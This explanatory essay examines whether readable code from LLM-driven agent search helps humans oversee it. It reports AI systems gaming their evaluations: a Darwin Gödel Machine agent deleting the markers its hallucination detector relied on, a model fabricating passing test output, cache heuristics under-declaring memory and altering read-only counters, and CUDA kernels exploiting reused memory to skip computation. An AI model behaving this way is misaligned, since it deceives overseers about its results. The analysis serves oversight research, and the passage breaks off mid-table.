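# Whether human-readable artifacts kept by agent search enable oversight

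## How agent search works and why its products are said to be easier to oversee

Agent search improves software by trial and selection. A language model (a neural network trained on text and able to write code) proposes a changed version of a program or a set of instructions, called a candidate. An automatic evaluator runs the candidate and returns a score. A selection rule then determines whether to store the candidate in an archive and whether later changes will start from it. A candidate's lineage is the sequence of earlier versions from which it was developed.

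The method descends from genetic programming, in which researchers use handwritten rules for mutating and recombining code to evolve populations of programs. Language models replaced the handwritten rules. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, evolved single functions of at most 10 to 20 lines. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, which evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines. Other groups applied the same method to the agents themselves, so that an agent improves its own code.

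Agent search keeps its candidates as text, so an engineer can read one, compare it with its parent and restore the parent. Developers present this as a safety advantage over training a neural network, which produces a very long list of numbers. The size of the advantage depends on what people manage to do with the text.

### One turn of the loop

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the example that most later work refers to. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for realistic systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) relies on test scores instead.

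The search starts from one coding agent, a Python codebase wrapped around a language model. The agent has one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. The model is frozen, meaning its weights (the numbers learned in training) don't change during the search. The agent may edit its own codebase but not the routine that picks parents and maintains the archive.

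Each turn begins with the choice of a parent. If an agent solves a fraction $\alpha$ of its test tasks and already has $n$ children that can still edit code, its weight in the draw is

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

and the chance of picking it is proportional to $w$. The first factor favours high scores, the second favours agents that the search has not explored much. Take an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children, and another that solves 40% and has none. Their weights come to 0.10 and 0.27, so the weaker agent is almost three times as likely to be the next parent. Every agent short of a perfect score keeps some chance of selection.

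The chosen parent agent then reads the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes one feature to add. It receives the proposal as an ordinary coding task, which it carries out on its own codebase. In the experiments, this step used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic.

The system then scores each new agent in stages, because full evaluations are expensive. The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real issues from open-source Python projects that an agent has to fix. Each agent first gets 10 tasks, mostly to check that it can still edit a codebase. If it can, it gets 50 more. Only an agent that solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive goes on to the full 200. The scores in the archive therefore differ in precision. From sampling alone, a 40% score on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, while a 50% score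 on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

In the last step, the DGM stores any agent that compiles and can still edit code, however badly it scores, and discards the rest. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the generated agents had that basic ability.

AlphaEvolve's loop has the same structure. Novikov and colleagues give it in six lines of pseudocode: sample a parent program and some others as inspiration, build a prompt, have the model generate a diff, apply the diff, run the evaluator, and store the result. A diff is the set of lines added and removed between two versions. AlphaEvolve's model writes it as search-and-replace blocks, each giving the exact old lines and their replacement. A person supplies the evaluator and uses comments to mark which parts of the code the search may change.

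The DGM ran for 80 iterations over about two weeks, producing one new agent per iteration. The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, against 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. Zhang and colleagues also ran both agents on the whole benchmark, where the rise was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%. These figures come from an old model, so they are useful for understanding how the search behaved, not what coding agents can do today.

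Without the archive, always building on the latest working agent, the search reached only 23.0% on SWE-bench. It reached 39.7% when it kept the archive but always picked the top scorer as parent. The record exists because the search needs it, and its use to an overseer is a by-product. The lineage of the eventual winner contains two dips, at iterations 4 and 56, where a child scored worse than its parent and the search built on it anyway. A reviewer who wants to know where the winning agent came from therefore has to read changes that looked like failures when they happened.

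A software engineer would recognise these kinds of changes. One let the file viewer show a range of lines instead of a whole file, and another let the editor replace a particular string. Later versions made several attempts at a task, used a second model call to pick the best, and took earlier failed attempts into account when making new ones.

### What a search keeps

An agent has two parts that a developer can improve. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write it as a pair $(\theta, \Sigma)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\Sigma$ for the scaffold, the code and prompts around the model that turn it into an agent. Training changes $\theta$ and leaves $\Sigma$ alone. Agent search, in its usual form, does the reverse. The readable things that it keeps, its artifacts, fall into a few kinds:

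- Programs, such as a scheduling rule or a mathematical search procedure, which do their job without any language model once the search is over.
- Prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives with every task.
- Whole scaffolds, as in the DGM, where tools, prompts and control logic all live in one codebase and can all change.
- Skills: stored procedures, in text or code, that an agent loads when a task calls for them.
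- Written memories, such as lessons from past failures or summaries of earlier work.

The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) sorts the field in much the same way. It groups memories, skills, tools and context as "assets", puts scaffolds and workflows under "architecture", and treats changes to the model as a separate branch.

These artifacts differ in how readable they are. The code of a standalone program specifies everything it does. A prompt is in plain English, but its effect depends on the frozen model that receives it. Memories can be stored in readable or unreadable forms, and Ren and colleagues call the readable form the default choice where safety auditing matters, because developers can inspect and correct it. However, readable records are verbose, and as they accumulate, a person or a model has to summarise them.

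A weight update from gradient training looks quite different to a reviewer. The training procedure calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats this many times. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the exact difference, but that difference is a list of perhaps billions of small numbers, none of which corresponds to an instruction or a new tool. Engineers can also undo the whole update by restoring a copy of the weights saved before training, but they can't read the change or remove only the part they dislike. They can do both with a diff to a Python file, at least when its parts don't depend on each other.

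*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that production systems treat self-modification of weights as out of scope for now. It considers skill writing safer, provided that a person reviews each new skill before it enters the permanent library and the library is under version control. Some systems already change both readable files and weights, however. *SIA* (2026) describes an agent that edits its scaffold until the gains level off and then trains the model's weights. The readable files of such a system record only part of what changed.

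### What the makers claim

The best-documented claim concerns Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while half its processors sit idle, and the idle half is then useless. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for ranking machines, and the rule it found takes seven lines. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take and $m$ the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

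$$-(c + m + m/c + c/m)$$

and Borg gives priority to the machine with the highest score. Anyone comfortable with algebra can see what this does. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The last two are smallest when $c$ and $m$ are equal, so they penalise a lopsided fit. A job that would take half of each resource scores −3. One that would take 20% of the processor capacity and 80% of the memory scores −5.25, although the two shares add up to the same total.

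Novikov and colleagues report that the rule recovers on average 0.7% of Google's fleet-wide computing resources. They also report that Google chose AlphaEvolve for the job over deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network. The reasons were performance and the advantages of human-readable code, which Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), lists as "interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment".

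The claim holds up well for this function, as the algebra above shows. It holds less obviously for AlphaEvolve's other products. The code behind its faster matrix-multiplication algorithms came from 15 successive mutations, and the diff runs to nearly two hundred lines, with changes to the optimiser, the loss function and the random noise added at several points. All of it is legible Python with comments, but it is harder to tell which of those changes were responsible for the improvement.

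The DGM's makers base their claim more on the history of the code than on its brevity. In their ethics statement, Zhang and colleagues write that they kept "a complete, auditable lineage (archive) of code changes and evaluations, enabling rollback" (a return to an earlier version). The Japanese company Sakana AI, a partner in the project, makes the point more strongly on its own page, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, which describes a "transparent, traceable lineage of every change" and credits it with exposing a candidate that had removed the markers meant to detect its faults. There is less evidence about routine review. The paper's safety discussion reports that the researchers monitored code changes and found nothing harmful, but it doesn't state how many changes they read or how many hours this took.

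Later papers repeat the claim, usually with a caveat. *Ouroboros* (2026), which describes a coding agent that develops its own core, says that the history in Git (the standard tool for tracking versions of code) lets people inspect and reverse changes. The same passage lists prompts, tests and review rules among the things the agent can alter as it evolves, so the agent could change the means of inspection unless something outside it protects them. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) proposes recording every self-modification as an event in a log, so that an engineer could replay a run as it stood before the change. It acknowledges that nobody has yet built or measured a self-improving agent on that design.

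In the DGM paper itself, Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could lead to "increasingly complex and uninterpretable internal logic" and so hinder human understanding and control. Sakana AI also mentions the possibility of systems too complicated for people to oversee by hand. The lineage can still be auditable, since a complete record of 80 small edits can exist even if nobody fully understands the final program.

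### From readable text to oversight

To oversee a search, people must be able to notice a fault in what it selected, understand the fault, decide what to do about it, and correct it in time. They can lack any one of these abilities while having the other three.

To notice a change, someone has to open the file at the right time. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) argues that current safety frameworks schedule reviews at the wrong time. They tie new assessments to training, so an agent can rewrite its scaffold between two training runs without triggering a review, even if every line of the rewrite is legible. The paper also hypothesizes, but does not test, that scaffold rewrites can increase what a frozen model can achieve, though its argument about scheduling does not depend on this.

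Understanding the selected text means knowing what it does when it runs and why it scored well. Deciding whether to accept it requires a standard to judge by and the authority to apply it. For example, a reviewer may fully understand the DGM's change to make several attempts at each task and keep the best, yet not know whether the extra computation is acceptable, because that isn't written in the code. Correcting the text means removing a fault before it does damage and before later candidates inherit it.

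The advantages claimed by the makers support some of these abilities more than others. Interpretability and debuggability help people understand the code, and debuggability also helps them correct it. Predictability helps whoever decides whether to deploy it. Ease of deployment is convenient for the operator but, if anything, leaves others less time to object. The DGM's lineage helps people correct problems and notice them afterward. None of these properties ensures that anyone will read the artifacts.

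Oversight depends on who reads the text and how much time they have, as well as on how readable it is. An engineer who knows Borg can check the seven-line scheduling rule in an afternoon. The same engineer could not check five hundred such rules in that time, and a manager who doesn't program could not check even one, although the text is just as readable in both cases.

A decade ago, lawyers and computer scientists had a similar argument about software that selects people for tax audits or visas. Many legal scholars wanted agencies to publish the source code. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) replied that disclosure is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision process is fair.

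Kroll and colleagues argue that access to source code is not sufficient for oversight, because most people cannot read it and even experts often struggle to predict what a program will do from its text. The standard example is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the open-source encryption library that hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on. The flaw came from a common programming error and passed the project's review. The best commercial tools for finding that type of error missed it because its structure differed slightly from what they looked for. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* dates its introduction to 2011 and its discovery to 2014, although the full code was public and skilled people worked on it throughout. Deliberately hidden flaws are even harder to catch. Kroll and colleagues cite an annual contest in which programmers write code that passes visual inspection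 but still misbehaves.

The program's text also doesn't fully determine what the program does, because the same line can behave differently with another version of a library, on another machine or at another time of day. Running the program reveals some of these differences, but testers can try only a finite number of inputs, and the program may treat an untested one differently. The mathematician H. G. Rice proved that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given nontrivial property. And a member of the public who reads the published rule still can't tell whether the agency applied it to her case.

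The argument that oversight does not require readable artifacts rests on techniques that prove something about a program without revealing it. For example, before an agency uses a rule, it can publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the rule while keeping it secret. The agency can later prove that each decision followed that rule.

Not all of this carries over to agent search. The overseer of a search is often the developer, who has the code, the data and the machines, and doesn't have to check whether the published version is the one in use. Kroll and colleagues single out machine learning as a poor fit for code review, because the code shows only the learning method and the decision rule is in the trained model. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule also came from an automated search over data, but the rule itself is seven lines of code that anyone can read. The objection still partly applies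 to agent scaffolds, because much of their behaviour comes from the model inside.

Kroll and colleagues still think that reading code has some use. A tester who can see the code can run every test available to one who can't, and can also see which inputs are likely to make the program behave differently. Kroll went further in *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018), arguing that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. He objects to the idea that publishing a program's code can replace the work of overseeing it.

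The 2016 article instead recommends designing for oversight from the start, because the tools available during construction are far more powerful than any added afterwards. In a small example from Borg, AlphaEvolve's function only ranks machines that Borg has already found to be available and able to run the job. A bad ranking could waste capacity, but it could not send a job to a machine that cannot run it, even if nobody reads the function.

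## What people have found by reading selected code

The best evidence that readable artifacts help an overseer comes from searches where somebody opened a high-scoring candidate and found a fault the score didn't reflect. Developers have described such finds in enough detail to retrace them for three systems: the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that writes cache rules, and a system that speeds up graphics-processor code. In AlphaEvolve's scheduling case, engineers had readable code to inspect and accepted it.

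### The missing markers

Zhang and colleagues tried the DGM on a problem they had noticed in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a made-up tool call and result as plain text instead of calling its tools. In their example, no tests had run, but the model's output reported that six tests of a web framework had all passed in 0.001 seconds and explained why they were so quick.

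Zhang and colleagues used the search to try to stop agents from inventing tool calls. They ran 150 iterations and scored each agent on only three SWE-bench tasks, because they reasoned that an agent that invents tool calls on one task will probably do so on others. Each task was worth up to 2 points. An agent earned the first point if the log contained no invented calls. Only then could it earn the second, which depended on whether it had really used tools in all its calls to the model. The agent's score was its average over the three tasks.

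The researchers detected invented tool calls by having the scaffold write special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. If the same markers appeared in the model's own prose, the model must have been imitating a tool call. The researchers told the agent not to change the markers. They also hid the checking functions from it, because it had cheated more often when it could see them.

Two agents, each a node in the tree of descent, scored well. Node 96 scored 1.67, which full marks on two tasks and half marks on a third would give. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool calls and then tried various remedies, such as deleting a tool call from the model's output when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues judged that node 96 had reduced the problem to some extent without cheating. Node 114 had only two modifications in its lineage and scored a perfect 2.0, so anyone choosing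 by score would have picked it over node 96.

The second modification changes one file in two places and makes it nine lines longer. Previously, every real tool call added three marked entries to the log, one each for the tool's name, input and result. The new code writes a single entry with the same three facts under ordinary labels. A few lines further down, the diff makes the same change to the entry for the model's reply. The accompanying comment reads "Use structured format instead of text markers".

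The edit is sensible software engineering. It combines three loose entries into one tidier record, keeps all the information about the tool call, and checks that there is a reply before recording it. A reviewer without context could easily approve it. But the detector searched the log for the markers, and the edit removed them, so the model could keep inventing tool calls without being flagged.

The comment is accurate and mentions the markers, but it omits the effect on the score. A reader who knows the agent was told to leave the markers alone can see the violation in the deleted lines within seconds, without running anything. The readers in this case had written both that instruction and the detector, so they were about as well placed as any reader could be to spot it.

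### Cache rules that undercounted their own memory

Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027), in *VULCAN*, found faults that are harder to see. They studied heuristics, the rules of thumb that computer systems use to manage resources such as caches. A cache is a small, fast store for data that programs are likely to need again. When it is full, an eviction heuristic picks which object to remove. The simplest, FIFO (first in, first out), removes the object that arrived first.

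The team had Claude Opus 4.5 write eviction heuristics for libCacheSim, a cache simulator, and scored them on ten recorded workloads. At this stage there were few restrictions on what the model could write. The first search ran for fifty iterations.

An eviction heuristic stores data about each object, such as how often programs have requested it. Each heuristic has to declare how many bytes it stores per object, and the simulator counts those bytes against the cache's capacity. Candidates from the search declared 16 bytes but used up to 40, so the simulator admitted more objects than the cache could really hold. This raised the hit rate, the share of requests that the cache can answer.

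How much this helps depends on object size. If objects average 100 bytes, a simulator that counts 116 bytes for each will admit about 21% more of them than one that counts 140. If they average 4,096 bytes, the advantage is only 0.6%. No line of the code looks suspicious in either case, so to find the fault a reader has to add up the sizes of the fields the heuristic keeps and compare the total with the number it declares.

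It isn't clear how common the fault was. In the main text of the version for the EuroSys 2027 conference, Dwivedula and colleagues write that "several" heuristics under-reported, including the best-performing one. In an appendix to the same version, they write that manual inspection found the problem in all fifty, so the top scorer had the fault on either account. The reported gains also differ. In the main text, the best heuristic beats FIFO by 1.2% to 13.66% after the team corrected the fault by hand, while the appendix gives gains of 3% to 5.1% with the fault still in place. Removing an unfair advantage shouldn't improve a heuristic's results, so these figures probably come from different runs or different measures.

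The appendix calls this reward hacking, another name for objective hacking. But it could equally have begun by mistake, since a model that adds a field and accidentally leaves the declared size unchanged produces the same code. The evaluator rewards that code whatever the cause.

The team then tried Claude Code, a coding agent that can explore a codebase and run commands by itself. According to the main text, they ran it ten separate times, each with a fixed budget, whereas the appendix describes ten successive rounds of one evolutionary search and much larger gains. Four of the ten heuristics changed internal simulator counters that heuristics may read but must not alter. In a similar example in the appendix, several heuristics, again including the best, stored the current time in a field belonging to the simulator. None of these heuristics repeated the false memory declaration.

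One of the ten also had a double-free bug, meaning it could free the same memory twice, which can crash a program or corrupt its data. libCacheSim can remove an object either by using the heuristic to choose one or by deleting a particular object by name. The evaluator used only the first method, and the bug was in the code for the second. The heuristic passed every test and came second among the ten. Dwivedula and colleagues don't describe how they found the bug, but it can't have been through the evaluator.

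Of these cases, this one most clearly shows the advantage of reading over testing, since a reader can inspect code that the tests never run. It also shows that a search can accumulate faults that don't raise the score. The double-free bug didn't improve the hit rate, but the search kept it because the evaluation didn't penalize it. Someone who reads only to catch cheating, and so looks for lines that affect the score, could miss it.

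Dwivedula and colleagues consider manual review impractical for code produced on this scale, so they instead built a restricted language that rules out such memory errors in advance.

### Kernels that were too fast

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent search for faster kernels. A kernel is a small program that runs one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for writing kernels. Most researchers never write one, because PyTorch, the standard Python library for neural networks, comes with kernels for the common operations. Lange's *The AI CUDA Engineer* presented the system and a public archive of its output, which the report's table of contents calls "A Verified CUDA Kernel Dataset".

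Sakana AI claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, but the claim was discredited within days. Import AI (2025), a weekly newsletter on AI research, reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they bypassed the evaluation. Other outsiders couldn't reproduce the speed-ups. Sakana AI then admitted in a statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that the search had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check in a number of cases.

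The benchmark underneath was KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks from Stanford. Each task supplies a reference program in PyTorch, and the candidate has to produce the same output faster. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a later revision of the benchmark, lists the cheating patterns its makers have seen, and one of them fits Sakana's description:

1. The evaluator runs the reference program, which leaves the right answer in the processor's memory.
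2. The evaluator runs the candidate, which asks for a block of memory for its own output. PyTorch can supply such a block without clearing it, and the block may be the one that the reference program has just given up.
3. The candidate does nothing and returns the block.
4. The evaluator compares the right answer with itself, finds no difference, and records an extremely short running time.

The kernel never writes to its output, which is easy to describe once someone has found it. But to understand why the kernel still passed, a reader has to know something about how PyTorch allocates memory and the order in which the evaluator runs the two programs, neither of which is in the kernel's code.

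METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) described this trick a few days before Sakana AI made its announcement. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had built its own kernel-writing agent and tested it on a cleaned-up KernelBench. Its researchers inspected solutions by hand and threw out one result that was "way too fast", which they believed had picked up the reference program's answer from reused memory. After the clean-up, the best of all METR's agents averaged a speed-up of about 2 times, and reached 30 times on the most favourable problem. These figures were good reason to inspect the code of any kernel with a claimed speed-up of 100 times.

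The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab has since used arithmetic to identify kernels that are implausibly fast. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. An NVIDIA H100 processor can do at most about 990 trillion per second, so the multiplication needs at least 0.138 milliseconds, and a kernel that finishes sooner hasn't done the full computation. A reviewer can apply this test to thousands of kernels without reading them, then read the ones that fail. The lab recommends carefully inspecting high-scoring outputs even after every automatic check, because in its experience new tricks appear when it blocks the old ones, and they are often harder to detect.

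Some incorrect code passed without using a trick. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes an audit in which OpenAI's o3-mini read three generated kernels for each of KernelBench's simplest tasks, listed possible flaws, and wrote a test for each flaw. In one kernel that KernelBench had graded as correct, parallel threads used one another's partial sums without synchronizing, so the kernel could give the right answer on one run and the wrong answer on the next. The method is useful because it turns a reader's suspicion into a test that an engineer can run.

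Sakana AI's own researchers also returned to the problem in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a new version of their search on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they excluded the more than 80 tasks they considered contaminated, the average fell to 1.49 times. They excluded most of these because Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the reference program inefficient, so the second average depends partly on how well that model reads code.

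They print two of the exploiting kernels in full, and together these show that cheating can be hard to spot by eye. The first has a speed-up of 123.6 times. Its task is to apply, in turn, a convolution, an average, the addition of a constant, a softmax, and some final scaling to a block of data. A softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Here the averaging leaves only one number in each list, and the softmax of a single number is always 1, so every output equals the same constant. The kernel contains dozens of lines that appear to compute the convolution, followed by the comment "Since we're applying softmax to a single value, it's always 1.0". It then ignores everything it has computed and writes the constant.

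That kernel is correct, because it returns the same output as the reference program for any input, and its comment describes the shortcut. An engineer might welcome it in a real application. It counts as an exploit only because the task's designers wanted to measure how fast a model could make a convolution run, but accidentally set a task that doesn't need one.

The second kernel multiplies a diagonal matrix (one that is zero everywhere off the diagonal) by an ordinary matrix, and runs 51 times as fast as the reference program. A reader will find nothing wrong with it. It multiplies each row by the matching diagonal entry, as a competent programmer would. The speedup is mostly due to the reference program, which does the same job wastefully. The selected code doesn't show this, so a reader has to open the reference program to find out.

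### A rule that engineers accepted

AlphaEvolve's seven-line scheduling rule for Google's data centres is the best-known case of readable code passing inspection and being deployed. Novikov and colleagues report that before accepting the rule, the engineers read it, scored it in a simulator built from past workloads, and then tested it on recent workloads that the search had not seen. After the rollout, they checked that the real savings matched the simulated ones.

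The paper is often cited, but it also gives little information about deep reinforcement learning, the rejected alternative, and no figures for the comparison. AlphaEvolve's rule performed better, so Google didn't have to give up any performance to get readable code. The case therefore shows only that the engineers valued readability, not how much. It would be stronger evidence if the neural network had scored slightly higher and they had still preferred the seven lines, because the size of the gap would then have shown roughly what they would give up for it.

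Because the rule is short, an engineer can also work out how it will treat a job that never occurred in the test data. Doing the same for one of the fifty cache heuristics would take much more effort, even though they are also readable code.

### How often readers miss what is in front of them

All these finds are anecdotes. People publish the faults they find, so the anecdotes don't show how often readers miss one. Measuring that requires planting faults and counting how often readers miss them. Software engineering researchers have done this with ordinary code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it goes into a program.

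*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) describes an online experiment with 146 participants, 105 of whom reported at least three years of professional experience. They reviewed code with a well-known kind of vulnerability, in which a program uses outside data without checking that it is safe. Participants found it more often when the code made a possible attack visible. The researchers then told those who had missed it that the code contained a vulnerability, and many found it on the second look. But 60 of the 146 (41%) still missed it.

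A follow-up experiment, *Less is More* (2022), measured the effect of the warning more directly. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues recruited 150 participants, most of them again with three or more years of professional experience, and asked some of them to pay attention to security while reviewing. The request made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Also giving them a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when the researchers had tailored it to the change under review and the vulnerabilities in it.

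These results fit the DGM case well. The edit that produced node 114 looks like routine tidying. A reviewer checking whether the code is clean and well organised will probably let it through, while one checking whether the agent has interfered with its own measurement will probably stop at the deleted markers. The cases differ in that the participants were looking at security flaws in somebody else's program, with little at stake, whereas an engineer who has spent months on a search knows its code far better. But the vulnerabilities were of a familiar type, and nobody had selected the code for its ability to pass a test.

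The other relevant experiments concern people who rely on a model's predictions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) gave participants predictions of New York apartment prices from a simple formula that used either two features or eight. Some participants saw how much each feature added to the price, while others saw only the inputs and the prediction. The predictions were the same whether or not participants saw the formula's workings, so any difference in behaviour between these groups had to come from what they could see. The researchers preregistered the design and analysis of the experiments, which had 3,800 participants in total.

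People who saw how the two-feature formula worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. In a typical test, the formula priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms much too high. The researchers suggest that information overload may explain this, because participants who were busy with the formula may have paid less attention to the odd apartment.

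Applying this result directly to engineers reading code would be a stretch, because the participants were members of the public, the "code" was a short sum, and the mistakes came from unusual inputs. Still, it undermines an assumption behind many claims for readable artifacts, that showing people more can't make them worse at catching errors. It also shows that a person can understand a rule well enough to predict its output and still fail to notice that the output is wrong.

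Language models can also read candidates. Lange and colleagues tuned the prompts of three model-based checkers on sets of 30 kernels, half of them faulty and half sound. The checker for compilation errors reached 82% accuracy, the one for memory errors 80%, and the one for numerical errors 73%. With so few kernels, each figure could easily be off by 7 points or more. Used as a filter before hardware tests, the checkers raised the share of valid kernels in forward-pass tasks from 55–70% to 80–85%. But they were designed to find broken kernels, and the softmax kernel isn't broken, so a checker of this kind would be right to pass it.

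### What the successful readings had in common

In the cases where reading worked, the decisive evidence was small. For node 114, it was a few deleted lines. For the cache heuristics, it was a declared number and the fields it should have covered. For the kernels, it was an output that the code never filled in. The diff format helped most with node 114 because it showed the deleted markers. In a listing of the finished program, a reader would have had trouble noticing that they were missing.

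The code usually also broke a definite rule. Agents had to leave the markers alone, heuristics had to declare their memory accurately and treat the counters as read-only, and kernels had to compute their output. The readers knew these rules, in several cases because they had written them. Where no such rule existed, reading the code was less conclusive. Two competent engineers could both understand exactly what the softmax kernel does and still disagree about whether it cheats.

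The readers also had a reason to inspect the code. METR's researchers and Sakana AI's critics had seen speed-ups that were hard to believe, Dwivedula and colleagues were asking whether generated code met the simulator's requirements, and the DGM's makers had seen a perfect score from an agent only two modifications removed from the initial one. The experiments by Braz and her colleagues suggest that having a reason to look may be the most important condition, and it is the one that readable text does least to provide. If cheating raises a candidate's reported speed-up only modestly, for example from a true 1.5 to 1.8, the result gives nobody a reason to read the code.

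None of these teams planted known faults among the candidates of an agent search and counted how many their reviewers caught. Their published findings show that a skilled and suspicious reader can catch a fault that the score missed, but they can't be used to estimate how many faults such readers miss.

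## Knowing that a candidate passed and knowing why

A reader can open a winning candidate, find nothing wrong with it, and still not know why it won. An overseer needs the reason, because it largely determines whether the score will hold up outside the search. There are five common ones:

- A new method. The candidate solves the problem in a way that its ancestors did not.
- Better-tuned constants. The method is unchanged, but numbers in the code, such as a step size or a time limit, suit the task better.
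- Chance. The candidate is no better than its rivals and had a lucky evaluation.
- Overfitting. The candidate really is better on the tests that guided the search, but only because it fits their peculiarities, and it does no better on new tasks of the same kind.
- Objective hacking. The candidate raises the score without doing what its designers wanted the score to measure.

The right response depends on why the candidate passed. A new method may be worth using elsewhere, while tuned constants may need retuning when the workload changes. A candidate that passed by luck is no better than its rivals, and one that overfitted or hacked the evaluation can be worse than the version it replaces. Several of these reasons can contribute to the same score.

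The code often doesn't show which reason applies. One of the runs described below contains the line `cooling_rate = 0.99992`. It belongs to simulated annealing, a procedure that makes random changes to a solution and accepts bad ones less often as a "temperature" falls. Any programmer who knows the procedure can see that the number sets how slowly the temperature falls. But the line looks the same whether 0.99992 works well in general, fits only the visible tests, or happened to be in a program that scored well by luck. To find out, you would have to know what the program would have scored with 0.99988, or on other tests, and the code doesn't contain that information.

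New methods can mislead a reader too. If one edit adds a sophisticated algorithm and also changes a constant, the reader will focus on the algorithm even if the constant produced the gain. Of the reasons a candidate might pass, objective hacking is the most likely to leave a visible trace, while chance leaves none. For example, node 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine hacked its objective by deleting the markers that its detector searched for.

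### The best of a hundred equal candidates

Suppose a search produces 100 candidates and tests each on 50 tasks. Suppose also that they are all equally good, with a true success rate of 40%. A typical candidate will solve about 20 of the 50 tasks, but some will do better by luck. The standard error of a single score is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.4\times 0.6}{50}} \approx 0.069$$

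or about 7 percentage points. The search doesn't report a typical score, however. It reports the highest of 100. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the expected value of the highest is

$$E[\text{best of } N] \approx p + c_N\,\sigma$$

where $c_N$ is the expected largest value among $N$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. With 100 candidates the expected best score is therefore $0.40 + 2.51 \times 0.069$, or about 57%, which is 17 points above the truth. A reader who looked through the winner's code for the source of those 17 points would be looking for something that isn't there.

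Testing the winner again on 200 new tasks corrects its inflated score. The expected score is now 40%, with a standard error of 3.5 points, so it will usually land between 33% and 47%. Nothing in the candidate adapted to the original tests, although the drop looks like overfitting. The correction works only if the team re-tests the winner alone. If it re-tests all 100 candidates on the new tasks and again reports the best score, the expected result is about 49%, because the new tasks were also used to select the winner.

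The formula assumes that the candidates' luck is independent. In a real search, candidates usually face the same tasks and share much of their code, so they tend to succeed and fail together. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce it from 17 points to 12.

The other assumption is that all candidates are equally good. If their true success rates instead vary around 40% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected best score rises to about 61%, and the candidate with that score has an expected true rate of about 47%. So the search has found a better-than-average candidate, but two thirds of its apparent lead over the average is luck.

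Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) observed such drops in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. Two search methods each designed agent scaffolds, picked the best one on a small validation set and ran it on a separate test set. A baseline did the same with scaffolds sampled independently, without evolution. Accuracy fell by more than 10% between validation and test for all three. The researchers attribute this to the noise of small validation sets, and the arithmetic above shows that noise can easily produce a fall of that size.

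To do this calculation, an overseer has to know how many candidates the search tried. The winning program doesn't record that number, but the archive does if it keeps the failed candidates.

### What 121 recorded searches contain

The most detailed evidence on why candidates score well comes from *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a dataset of 121 complete runs of four search frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve) with five language models. Each run lasted 100 iterations on one of 16 tasks. Six were mathematical problems in Python, such as packing circles, and ten were C++ problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site.

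The runs produced 10,672 different programs. The dataset, EvoTrace, stores each program's full source, parent and score, along with the prompt that led to it and what an engineer needs to run it again. The team also wrote EvoReplay, a software package that re-runs parts of a search with one thing changed.

After reading a sample of edits, Pelleriti and colleagues settled on nine types:

| Edit type | What the edit does |
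|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Changes numbers or settings and leaves the algorithm alone |
| Local refinement | Adjusts part of an existing routine |
| Architectural change | Replaces a core block with a substantively different approach |
| Composition | Adds a component beside the existing ones |
| Efficiency | Gets the same behaviour at lower cost |
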